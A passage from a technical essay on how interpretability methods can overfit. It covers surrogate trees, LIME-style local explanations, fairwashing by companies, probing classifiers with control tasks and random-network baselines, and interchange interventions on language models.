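2. Start with a single leaf that returns the target's most common answer under $P$.
3. For each leaf, draw $n$ new inputs from $P$ that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf.
4. Query the target on these inputs.
5. For every feature $i$ and threshold $t$, estimate how much the question "is $x_i\le t$?" would help to separate the target's answers, and keep the best question.
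6. Split the leaf whose best question helps most, then repeat until the tree reaches its size limit or no question helps.

The measure in the fifth step is Gini impurity. For a set of conditions $C$, it is

$$H(C)=\Big(1-\sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y\mid C]^2\Big)\Pr[C]$$

which is zero when the target gives the same answer to every input that meets the conditions. If $C_N$ stands for the conditions on the path to leaf $N$, the gain from a split is the impurity it removes:

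$$G(i,t)=H(C_N)-H(C_N\wedge x_i\le t)-H(C_N\wedge x_i>t)$$

The third step does most to prevent overfitting. The conditions on a path confine each feature to an interval, and a Gaussian restricted this way is easy to sample from directly. An older method, born-again trees, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf. After ten even splits, it keeps about one input in 1,000, so 20,000 draws leave only about 20 examples.

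Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree it builds with $n$ samples per node. For any $\varepsilon,\delta>0$ there is an $n$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\hat T(x)=T^*(x)]\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The proof assumes that $P$ has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded region, and that no two splits tie for best.

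The theorem covers the error from having too few samples, but it doesn't guarantee that $T^*$ resembles the target. Suppose a network approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts, and both are spread evenly and independently over the same range. A tree with one question can agree with this network on at most 75% of applicants, however many samples the analyst draws. The guarantee also holds only under $P$, which may differ from the real population. For example, a Gaussian $P$ can generate a patient whose smoking status is 0.4 rather than 0 or 1, or one with diagnoses that never occur together.

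In practice the extra samples helped. The extracted trees had higher held-out fidelity than CART trees in all 12 comparisons, including these:

| Target | Measure | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer, neural network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Dermatology, neural network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
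| Student grades, random forest | Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The prostate data cover only 97 patients, so CART had few examples to learn from. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the improvement was eight points for the forest and two for the neural network trained on the same data.

### Unstable splits

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether repeated extractions give the same tree. For the diabetes task, they extracted ten trees with each method and compared every pair, counting two nodes as equal if they had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples, an average of 52% of nodes matched for their method and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples, the averages were 67% and 25%. The extra data barely helped the born-again trees, probably because few of the added samples reached the deeper nodes. Even with the better method and 20,000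 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between two extractions.

If the black box stays fixed and only the sample changes, any difference between two surrogate trees comes from the sample. A node that changes from sample to sample therefore partly reflects the sample, which is overfitting. A fidelity score can easily fail to show this. Suppose a split on missed loan payments agrees with the bank's network on 80% of applicants, a split on late utility bills agrees on 79%, and the two splits give different answers for 10%. With 100 applicants per sample, the utility bill split will look better in about a third of samples. With 10,000, it will look better in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. Picking the wrong split lowers fidelity by one percentage point, but it changes the reason the bank gives for refusing someone.

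*Approximation Trees* (2018) describes a cleaner version of the stability test, which fixes one random forest and extracts a tree from it 100 times. Raising the limit on generated samples from 10,000 to 100,000 and then to a million made the trees' structure much more stable. Finding the best split could require a very large sample. Larger trees also agreed slightly more with the forest, which the paper attributes to "overfitting" it.

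It matters that the target model stays fixed, because trees extracted from different models can differ in ways that reflect real differences between the models. In earlier experiments, Bastani and colleagues trained neural networks to identify the origin of wines. Five reached an F1 of at least 0.955, and the rest scored 0.741 or less. None of the trees extracted from the five better networks used the feature "chlorides", and its presence in a tree was almost perfectly correlated with poor performance by the network.

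### Explaining a single decision

The trees above are global surrogates, which imitate the target over the whole population. A local surrogate only has to imitate it near one input, such as a single applicant. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, queries the target on each, and fits a simple model that gives more weight to the copies closest to the original:

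$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$z$ is an altered copy of the original, and $z'$ is a simplified description of that copy, for example a list of which words remain in a text. $D$ is a distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it becomes less similar to the original. $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the usual version, $g$ is linear and $\Omega$ limits it to at most $K$ non-zero weights, so the explanation is a short list of features, each with its weight.

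Too few altered copies can give a perfect fit and a useless explanation. Let $u$ be a change in an applicant's income and $v$ a change in their debts, both in units of $10,000. Suppose that near this applicant the network's probability of approval is $0.50+0.10u-0.10v$, plus small ripples of about 0.02. LIME draws three samples:

| Change in income ($u$) | Change in debts ($v$) | Network's probability |
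|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

A linear surrogate with an intercept and two weights can pass through any three such points. The result is $0.50-0.08u+0.10v$, which implies that more income hurts the applicant and more debt helps. The fit is perfect, so the proximity weights make no difference. If the third sample had instead been $u=1$, $v=0$, where the network gives 0.62, the surrogate would have been $0.50+0.12u-0.10v$, which also fits perfectly but has the right signs.

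One new query is enough to show that the surrogate is wrong. At $u=1$, $v=-1$, the network gives about 0.70 and the surrogate gives 0.32. Fitting the surrogate to a larger sample solves the problem. If there were 5,000 independent samples, each feature typically changed by one unit, and the ripples behaved like random noise, the weights would be accurate to about 0.0003. The surrogate would then explain the network better, even though its $R^2$ on the fit set would fall from 1 to about 0.98.

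Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the same samples that LIME used to fit it. This would give both three-sample surrogates a perfect score. Drawing a second set of samples requires only more queries, but queries can be slow. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to explain a random forest's prediction with 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction by an image network.

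Checking the surrogate only at the applicant's own details is weaker still, since both surrogates return exactly 0.50 there. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, distinguish this "point fidelity" from neighbourhood fidelity, the average squared error over nearby inputs. They also trace some bad explanations to the target, because a network with abrupt kinks has no good local linear approximation, and a small change in the input can completely change the best one. They penalise the network during training for being hard to approximate locally. This improved the fidelity of explanations by at least 25% on seven regression datasets and a medical task, and slightly improved accuracy. Only those who train the target can do this, so it doesn't help an outside auditor.

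### When the surrogate has to reuse real data

LIME can always draw more samples by altering the input it is explaining, but many of them may be unrealistic. Some other methods, such as MAPLE, use only real inputs. They reweight one finite sample from the population for each input they explain, so that nearby examples count most. Every explanation can therefore overfit to that same sample.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, bound how badly this can go. Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, starts with a real applicant $x$ and picks a nearby point $x'$. It then uses the surrogate built for $x'$ to predict the target's output for $x$, and averages the squared error:

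$$\text{MNF}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim N_x}\big[(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

$D$ is now the population, $N_x$ is a distribution over points near $x$, and $g_{x'}$ is the surrogate built for $x'$. Lower values are better, even though the measure is called fidelity. Ordinary neighbourhood fidelity tests the surrogate for a real applicant on points scattered around that applicant. The mirrored version tests surrogates built for those nearby points on the real applicant, so it doesn't reward a surrogate for matching the target on applicants who could never exist.

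With high probability over the draw of a sample $S$ of $m$ inputs, the bound is

$$\text{MNF on the population}\ \le\ \text{MNF on the sample}\ +\ O\big(\rho_S\,\mathcal{R}_S\,\ln m\big)$$

$\mathcal{R}_S$ is the Rademacher complexity of the local surrogates, which measures how well they can fit random labels. It typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The other factor, $\rho_S$, measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It equals 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt m$ if none overlap, in which case it cancels the benefit of a larger sample.

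Li and colleagues work out a simple case in which each neighbourhood covers a fraction $1/m^{1-k}$ of the population and so contains $m^k$ of the $m$ sampled inputs. In this case, $\rho_S=\sqrt{m^{1-k}}$ and the product $\rho_S\mathcal{R}_S$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m^k}$. An explanation built on 100 nearby applicants therefore has about as much room to overfit as an ordinary model trained on 100 examples, even if the full sample contains 10,000.

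A linear surrogate can fit a narrow neighbourhood more easily, but it has fewer examples to learn from. Li and colleagues saw this trade-off in neural networks trained on several regression datasets. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the surrogate's error on the sample it was fitted to rose steadily, but its error on held-out inputs fell over part of the range. The gap between the two errors usually narrowed.

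The bound applies to the average over all explanations, so a particular applicant's explanation may be much worse. It assumes the target and the neighbourhoods were chosen with separate data. For images and other inputs with many dimensions, neighbourhoods hardly overlap and the bound is almost uninformative. The bound is also unnecessary for LIME when fresh samples are unlimited.

### Flexible local surrogates

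If a linear surrogate fits badly even with plenty of samples, the obvious fix is a more flexible one. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's linear model with a tree whose splits are gradual instead of sharp. They compared the two on eight datasets, with a neural network as the target. They measured stability by how similar the feature weights were across repeated runs, where 1 means that the weights always had the same proportions:

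| Dataset | Local $R^2$, linear | Local $R^2$, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The flexible surrogate had higher fidelity than the linear one on seven of the eight datasets, but on Digits this came with a clear loss of stability. The linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time on Digits, yet it reproduced less than a quarter of the variation in the network's outputs. Instability suggests overfitting, but stability alone proves little, because a surrogate that is too simple can be consistently wrong.

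Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that somewhat lower stability can be useful, because more varied explanations raise the chance of finding the most faithful one. That only helps if someone runs the method many times and can tell which explanation is best, which an applicant who receives one letter from the bank can't do.

Better sampling may matter more than a more flexible surrogate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, drew samples directly from a ball around the input and fitted a model made of joined straight pieces. They scored each surrogate on 50,000 synthetic points, and theirs had a typical error 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. But LEMON, an existing method that uses the same kind of sampling with an ordinary linear surrogate, had already cut the error by 47%.

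LIME's default kernel width is part of the problem. It is $\tfrac34\sqrt d$ for $d$ features, or about 2.7 for the 13 features of a wine dataset, which Shrestha and colleagues consider too wide to count as local. For a neural network trained on that dataset, LIME's error was 0.064 at a width of 0.1 but 0.499 at the default, on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Their new method's errors at the same widths were 0.008 and 0.202. Shrestha and colleagues also describe their explanations as more stable, but they measured how much the error varied between inputs. That doesn't show that a second run would select the same features.

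### Can a surrogate be wrong and still be useful?

Rudin argues that better fitting can't solve the basic problem, because a surrogate that matched its target perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. Any surrogate worth building must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users have two models to troubleshoot. Rudin recommends deploying an interpretable model from the start instead. For example, a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs.

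Ribeiro and colleagues grant that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and ask only that it hold near the input in question. More generally, a known limit on the surrogate's error is enough to support some claims. If the surrogate and target disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population, their overall refusal rates can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If a tree refuses 15% of applicants and disagrees with the network on 5%, the network refuses between 10% and 20%. But within a group that makes up a fraction $q$ of the population, the refusal rates can differ by up to $\varepsilon/q$. In this example, that is 50 percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants.

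An analyst can also draw a claim from a surrogate and then test it on the target. The extracted diabetes tree classified some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have acted to reduce their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed the same pattern in the forest, so the claim no longer depended on the tree. They also checked four questions from their user study against the forest. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four, and a competing rule list's answers matched on three. Four questions are too few to show much, since a tree that was right only half the time would get all four right one time in 16.

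These replies work for an analyst who can keep querying the target. Rudin's objection is much harder to answer for someone who receives a single explanation and cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

### Fairwashing

So far the errors have been accidents. A company can also search for a surrogate whose errors are convenient. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting a false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a company that must explain its decisions to a group of people who have complained. Their algorithm searches for short lists of if-then rules $c$ that minimise

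$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}(c)+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}(c)+\lambda\cdot\text{length}(c)$$

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising $\beta$ favours rule lists that look fair over those that match the target closely. The company then picks the rule list it prefers.

On census data, the target model was a random forest that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The chosen rule list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people, but its unfairness between men and women was only 0.058, compared with 0.13 for the forest. An auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the forest and the least important in the rule list. The results were weaker on recidivism data, where unfairness between racial groups fell from 0.17 in the target model to 0.080 in the rule list, but the two agreed on only 74.8%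 of people.

A surrogate that agrees with its target on 90.8% of people still disagrees on 9.2%. If the two groups are the same size, it can misstate the gap between them by up to 18.4 percentage points, which is more than the forest's entire gap of 13 points.

Testing a surrogate on held-out people offers little protection against a company that uses it to make an unfair model look fair. The 2019 experiments had suggested that such a test might catch the company, because fidelity was slightly lower on people outside the group that complained. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tried four datasets, several kinds of target model and four definitions of fairness. Logistic regression surrogates with less than half the target's unfairness still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in census data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in COMPAS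 records and 90% in credit card data. The trade-off between fidelity and apparent fairness was about the same on people the company had not seen. One surrogate built to make a neural network look fair agreed with it on 95% of people, and with three other models trained for the same task on 93% to 95%.

These surrogates had learned rules that hold for new people but leave out much of the disparity, rather than memorizing their fit sets. Many different surrogates can agree with a target almost equally well, and the company can choose among them. Aïvodji and colleagues therefore propose computing the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates above a given fidelity. If the range is wide, an auditor can learn little from a high fidelity score about whether the target is fair. An auditor who can query the target on a representative set of people can more simply skip the surrogate and compute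 the disparity from the target's own decisions.

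## When does a probe read the network, and when does it learn the answers itself?

Trees and local surrogates imitate a target's outputs. A probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the target's activations. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech. The linguist runs sentences through the model, saves the vector of activations $h$ that one layer produces for each word, and pairs each vector with the word's correct tag (noun, verb and so on) from a corpus that people have annotated. The language model stays frozen, and only the probe learns. The simplest probe is linear:

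$$p(\text{tag}\mid h)=\operatorname{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

Training sets $A$ and $b$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A larger probe, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has one or more layers of nonlinear units between its input and output. If the probe tags words accurately in new sentences, the linguist concludes that the probed layer encodes parts of speech.

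This inference has a weakness that the credit tree did not. The tree learned from the network's own decisions, whereas a probe learns from human annotators' tags, so a probe's high held-out score shows agreement with the annotators rather than with the network. The network contributes only the vectors. If those vectors merely identify each word, the probe can learn for itself that "dog" is a noun, and the linguist will credit the network with knowledge that the probe picked up in training.

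### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task that a probe can solve only by memorizing. They assign a random tag to each distinct word. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it has that tag wherever it appears. The language model cannot have learned these assignments, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

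Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained each probe on about 40,000 sentences and tested it on others:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |

The MLP with one hidden layer got 92.8% of the random tags right in sentences outside its training set. Holding out sentences doesn't expose this kind of memorization, because the probe memorizes a tag for each word and new sentences consist mostly of old words.

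The MLP's 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo groups words by part of speech, since the same probe does almost as well on random tags. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence, although this probe could also memorize the tags of many words. Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the real score came from memorization, because a probe that could have memorized 71% of the tags may have found a rule that made memorizing unnecessary.

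In dependency edge prediction, a harder task, the probe has to find which word in the sentence each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative.

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, mostly failed. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to no more than a few dozen worked much better. It raised selectivity on part-of-speech tags from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. They also warn that a small gap between training and test accuracy, the usual aim of regularization, doesn't guarantee selectivity. A probe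 that has memorized the vocabulary can have a small gap because the training and test sentences use the same words.

The larger probe also often mistagged "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where annotators had marked it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and combined them itself. If so, the plural proper noun category came from the larger probe, and the linear probe's answers were closer to what ELMo represents.

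### Should memorization count against a probe?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorizing. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

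$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the representation, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information the representation carries about the tag is the difference, $H(T) - H(T\mid R)$. We can't compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but a probe $q$ gives an upper bound on it, $H_q(T\mid R)$, which is the average surprisal of the correct tag under the probe. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest one. Weakening a probe to make it more selective makes the estimate worse.

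For English, uncertainty about a word's tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 bits when a deep MLP used the activations of BERT, a widely used language model. So the activations carried at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks directly. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns each word's stored tag and guesses the most common tag for new words, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that memorize badly. But people memorize words too, and knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing English. They respond to the misread company names by arguing that larger probes make fewer errors overall, so switching to a simpler probe would cause more misreadings than it prevents.

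They acknowledge an awkward consequence of their own framework. If BERT gives no two sentences the same vectors, then a sentence can in principle be recovered from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. A perfect probe would therefore get the same score on the trained network, the untrained one and the raw text, and that score would reflect a property of English rather than anything a network had learned.

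The two sides are therefore measuring different things. Mutual information measures how much anyone could recover from a layer with unlimited data and effort. Selectivity compares a particular probe's accuracy on the real task with the accuracy it could reach by memorizing words. Someone who claims that a network *learned* parts of speech needs more than mutual information, because plain text also has high mutual information with parts of speech.

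Pimentel and colleagues measure how much more information BERT's vectors provide than those of a simple baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. On part-of-speech tags, BERT provided more information than fastText in only five of 11 languages, and by at most 9%. In Turkish the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible in theory because BERT's vectors also identify the word. With the training data they had, the probes had not learned to extract all the information in the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave others to define "easily".

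Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in the same year, is one way to define it. The method charges a probe for everything it has to learn. In one version, the researcher divides the training examples into blocks, predicts the tags in each block with a probe trained only on the earlier blocks, and adds up the surprise:

$$L=-\sum_i \log_2 p_{i-1}(\text{tags in block } i\mid \text{activations in block } i)$$

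Here $p_{i-1}$ is the probe trained on the blocks before block $i$, and $p_0$ guesses evenly among the tags. With 45 possible tags, an even guess takes about 5.5 bits per word. Suppose two layers both allow 97% accuracy in the end, but a probe needs 100 words to get there on one layer and 10,000 on the other. If it guesses evenly until then, the slower layer takes about 54,000 more bits, even though the final accuracy is the same. Memorizing random tags takes many bits because the probe can't predict the tag of a word it hasn't seen. The method measures how much effort it takes to learn the property from the activations, but a low bit count doesn't show that training put the property there.

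### What the probe memorized in practice

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) estimates how much a probe memorized on the real task, whereas a control task shows only what it could memorize. The paper splits the training sentences into two random halves and trains the probe on one of them. Some words in the test sentences occur only in the half used for training, and others only in the unused half. Because the split is random, the two groups of words are comparable, and any difference in accuracy between them reflects memorization.

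The experiments probed a Czech-to-English translation system for parts of speech. They compared fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, with contextual activations, which depend on the surrounding words:

| Vectors and probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, linear | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
| Fixed, linear | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Fixed, MLP | 30,000 | 98.4% | 94.2% |
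| Contextual, linear | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Contextual, linear | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Contextual, MLP | 30,000 | 97.7% | 96.1% |

When trained on fixed vectors from only 50 sentences, the linear probe memorized heavily. More data lowered its accuracy on seen words and raised it on unseen ones, presumably because it could no longer store every word and had to rely on what the vectors had in common. On contextual activations with the full training set, the gap between seen and unseen words disappeared.

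The MLP's gap on contextual activations was only 1.6 points, even though Hewitt and Liang's MLPs could memorize over 90% of random tags. A probe that can memorize therefore doesn't necessarily do so when it can more easily use information in the activations. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different networks and languages. The seen-and-unseen test also provides little evidence about common words. A word that occurs in ten training sentences has only about a one in 1,000 chance of falling entirely in the unseen half, so nearly all the words in the test are rare.

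### Control tasks also measure the representation

Hewitt and Liang intended control accuracy to measure the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether it does by running the same control task on a trained GPT-2 language model and one with random weights. They used a linear probe, an MLP, and their own method, probing via prompting. This method learns a string of 200 artificial words to put before the input, and GPT-2 then predicts the tag itself, without a separate classifier.

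| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, random | Control, trained | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods when the network's weights were random, so it depends on the network as well as the method. In a control task, the probe must recognize each word before it can recall the word's tag, and some networks make words easier to recognize than others.

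The choice of test can change which method looks best. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns a lot on its own. But on random GPT-2, it hardly beats always guessing the most common tag, which would score 12.6%, while the MLP reaches 47.9%. By that standard, prompting learns the least on its own. Li and colleagues trust the random-network comparison more. However, prompting relies on GPT-2 itself to predict the tags, and a random GPT-2 may be unable to follow any prompt, so failure on a random network doesn't prove that a method can only read what is already there.

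Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers also shows how much the representation matters. They ran the linear probe on both of ELMo's layers, and on an untrained layer that received ELMo's ordinary word vectors:

| Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

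A probe on ELMo's second layer is barely more accurate than one on an untrained layer. But words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe there probably relies less on memorizing words for similar accuracy. Selectivity is informative here because only the layer changes, not the probe. Random weights made memorization easier in this experiment but harder in GPT-2, probably because the untrained ELMo layer still received trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 had no trained components.

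### Probing a network that has learned nothing

An untrained network can also serve as a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a test on a BERT with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 IMDb film reviews, averaged each review's activations over its words, and trained a simple probe on the averages to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe's cross-validated accuracy was clearly better than guessing, even though this BERT had never been trained on any text.

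Cross-validation tested the probe on reviews it had not been trained on. The probe classified them successfully because a random network still passes on information about its input. Each word starts out as its own random vector, and the average over a review keeps a scrambled but consistent record of which words occurred. From the labelled reviews, a probe can learn which direction in this record corresponds to "awful" and which to "wonderful". What it learns also works on new reviews because they use the same words.

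The held-out score is therefore real, and more held-out reviews would confirm it. But however many reviews we test, the score shows only that a probe can predict sentiment from these activations, not that the network computes sentiment.

A better test compares the trained network with many random ones. The researchers train the same kind of probe on $B$ random networks and count how many score at least as well as the probe on the trained network:

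$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{B+1}$$

With $B=100$, a result is significant at the 5% level only if at most four random networks match the trained one. The researchers applied this test to three claims.

The sentiment test used 1,000 sentences. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the later layers showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

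For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers.

The third claim was that language models represent geography. The researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places given their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the word vectors, and by the end of the network they beat the random layers by far more than chance would explain. So the trained layers improve on the geography in the word vectors, but a comparison with random guessing would have credited the layers with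 all the geography the probe found.

The choice of null model determines what the test can show. Randomizing every layer tests whether training mattered, while randomizing only the upper layers tests whether those layers added anything. Neither comparison shows that the network *uses* the information the probe finds, since a layer might carry a place's latitude without any later layer depending on it.

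### From probes to algorithms

To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see whether its output changes as expected. Some also claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm. That claim requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, and the map can overfit just as a probe can.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They consider an algorithm with one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second. The algorithm then outputs the other person's name. An interchange intervention tests whether a network works this way:

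1. Run the network on the sentence above, called the base, in which the second person named is the giver. Save the activations of a middle layer.
2. Run it on another sentence, called the source, in which the first person named is the giver. Save the activations of the same layer.
3. Use a map $\phi$ to translate both sets of activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable.
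4. Replace those coordinates in the base with the ones from the source, translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's. With its variable switched, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and outputs "Kristi".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It is a stricter measure than probe accuracy because the network itself has to produce the answer from the altered activations.

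But nobody knows in advance which coordinates hold the variable, so researchers train $\phi$ on many swaps until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. A high score may mean that the network implements the algorithm, or that $\phi$ has learned to steer the network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be as complicated as one likes, a perfect map always exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

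- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Since a layer's activations identify the input, the map can compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in a chosen coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the result back into activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer. The map is in effect a lookup table with an entry for every input and every swap. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn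 such a map from limited data.

Their experiments show that learning such a map can be surprisingly easy. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using a reversible neural network as $\phi$. On models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because a random network violates the fifth assumption. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but their most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began.

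### How the maps did on unseen inputs

The 100% scores came from held-out sentences, so a standard held-out test had not exposed the problem. But the training and test sentences shared names. In an experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing. The nonlinear map failed on the random network but still worked perfectly on the trained one.

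The map for the random network had apparently learned to handle particular names. Splitting the data by sentence had failed to separate a network that can do the task from one that can't, but splitting it by name did.

Even new inputs do not always show whether a probe reads the network or has learned the answers itself. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The task takes three true-or-false values, $p$, $q$ and $r$, each true when a given pair of vectors is equal. One algorithm computes $(p\wedge q)\vee(q\wedge r)$, where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Another computes $q\wedge(p\vee r)$. Both always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ.

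Researchers trained a network to use one of two algorithms and built that algorithm's intermediate steps into one layer. At that layer, a linear map scored almost perfectly for the correct algorithm and about 75% for the wrong one. With a nonlinear map, the difference almost vanished. The test used freshly generated random vectors, so the nonlinear map couldn't have been recalling stored inputs. More likely, it had learned a general rule for converting one algorithm's intermediate steps into the other's. That rule works on new inputs, so no held-out set drawn in the same way would expose it.

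### Is linearity the remedy?

These results suggest restricting probes and maps to linear functions. A linear map can rotate the activations to find the right direction, but it can't do much computation of its own. In the experiment with a known algorithm, the linear map identified that algorithm. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's score rose during training at roughly the same rate as the model's ability, while the complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. The linear probe was also the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's tests.

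Even a linear probe can learn the answers itself. One memorized 71% of random tags, and Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that the maps can learn part of the task. A linear probe on a random network can also predict sentiment from which words occurred.

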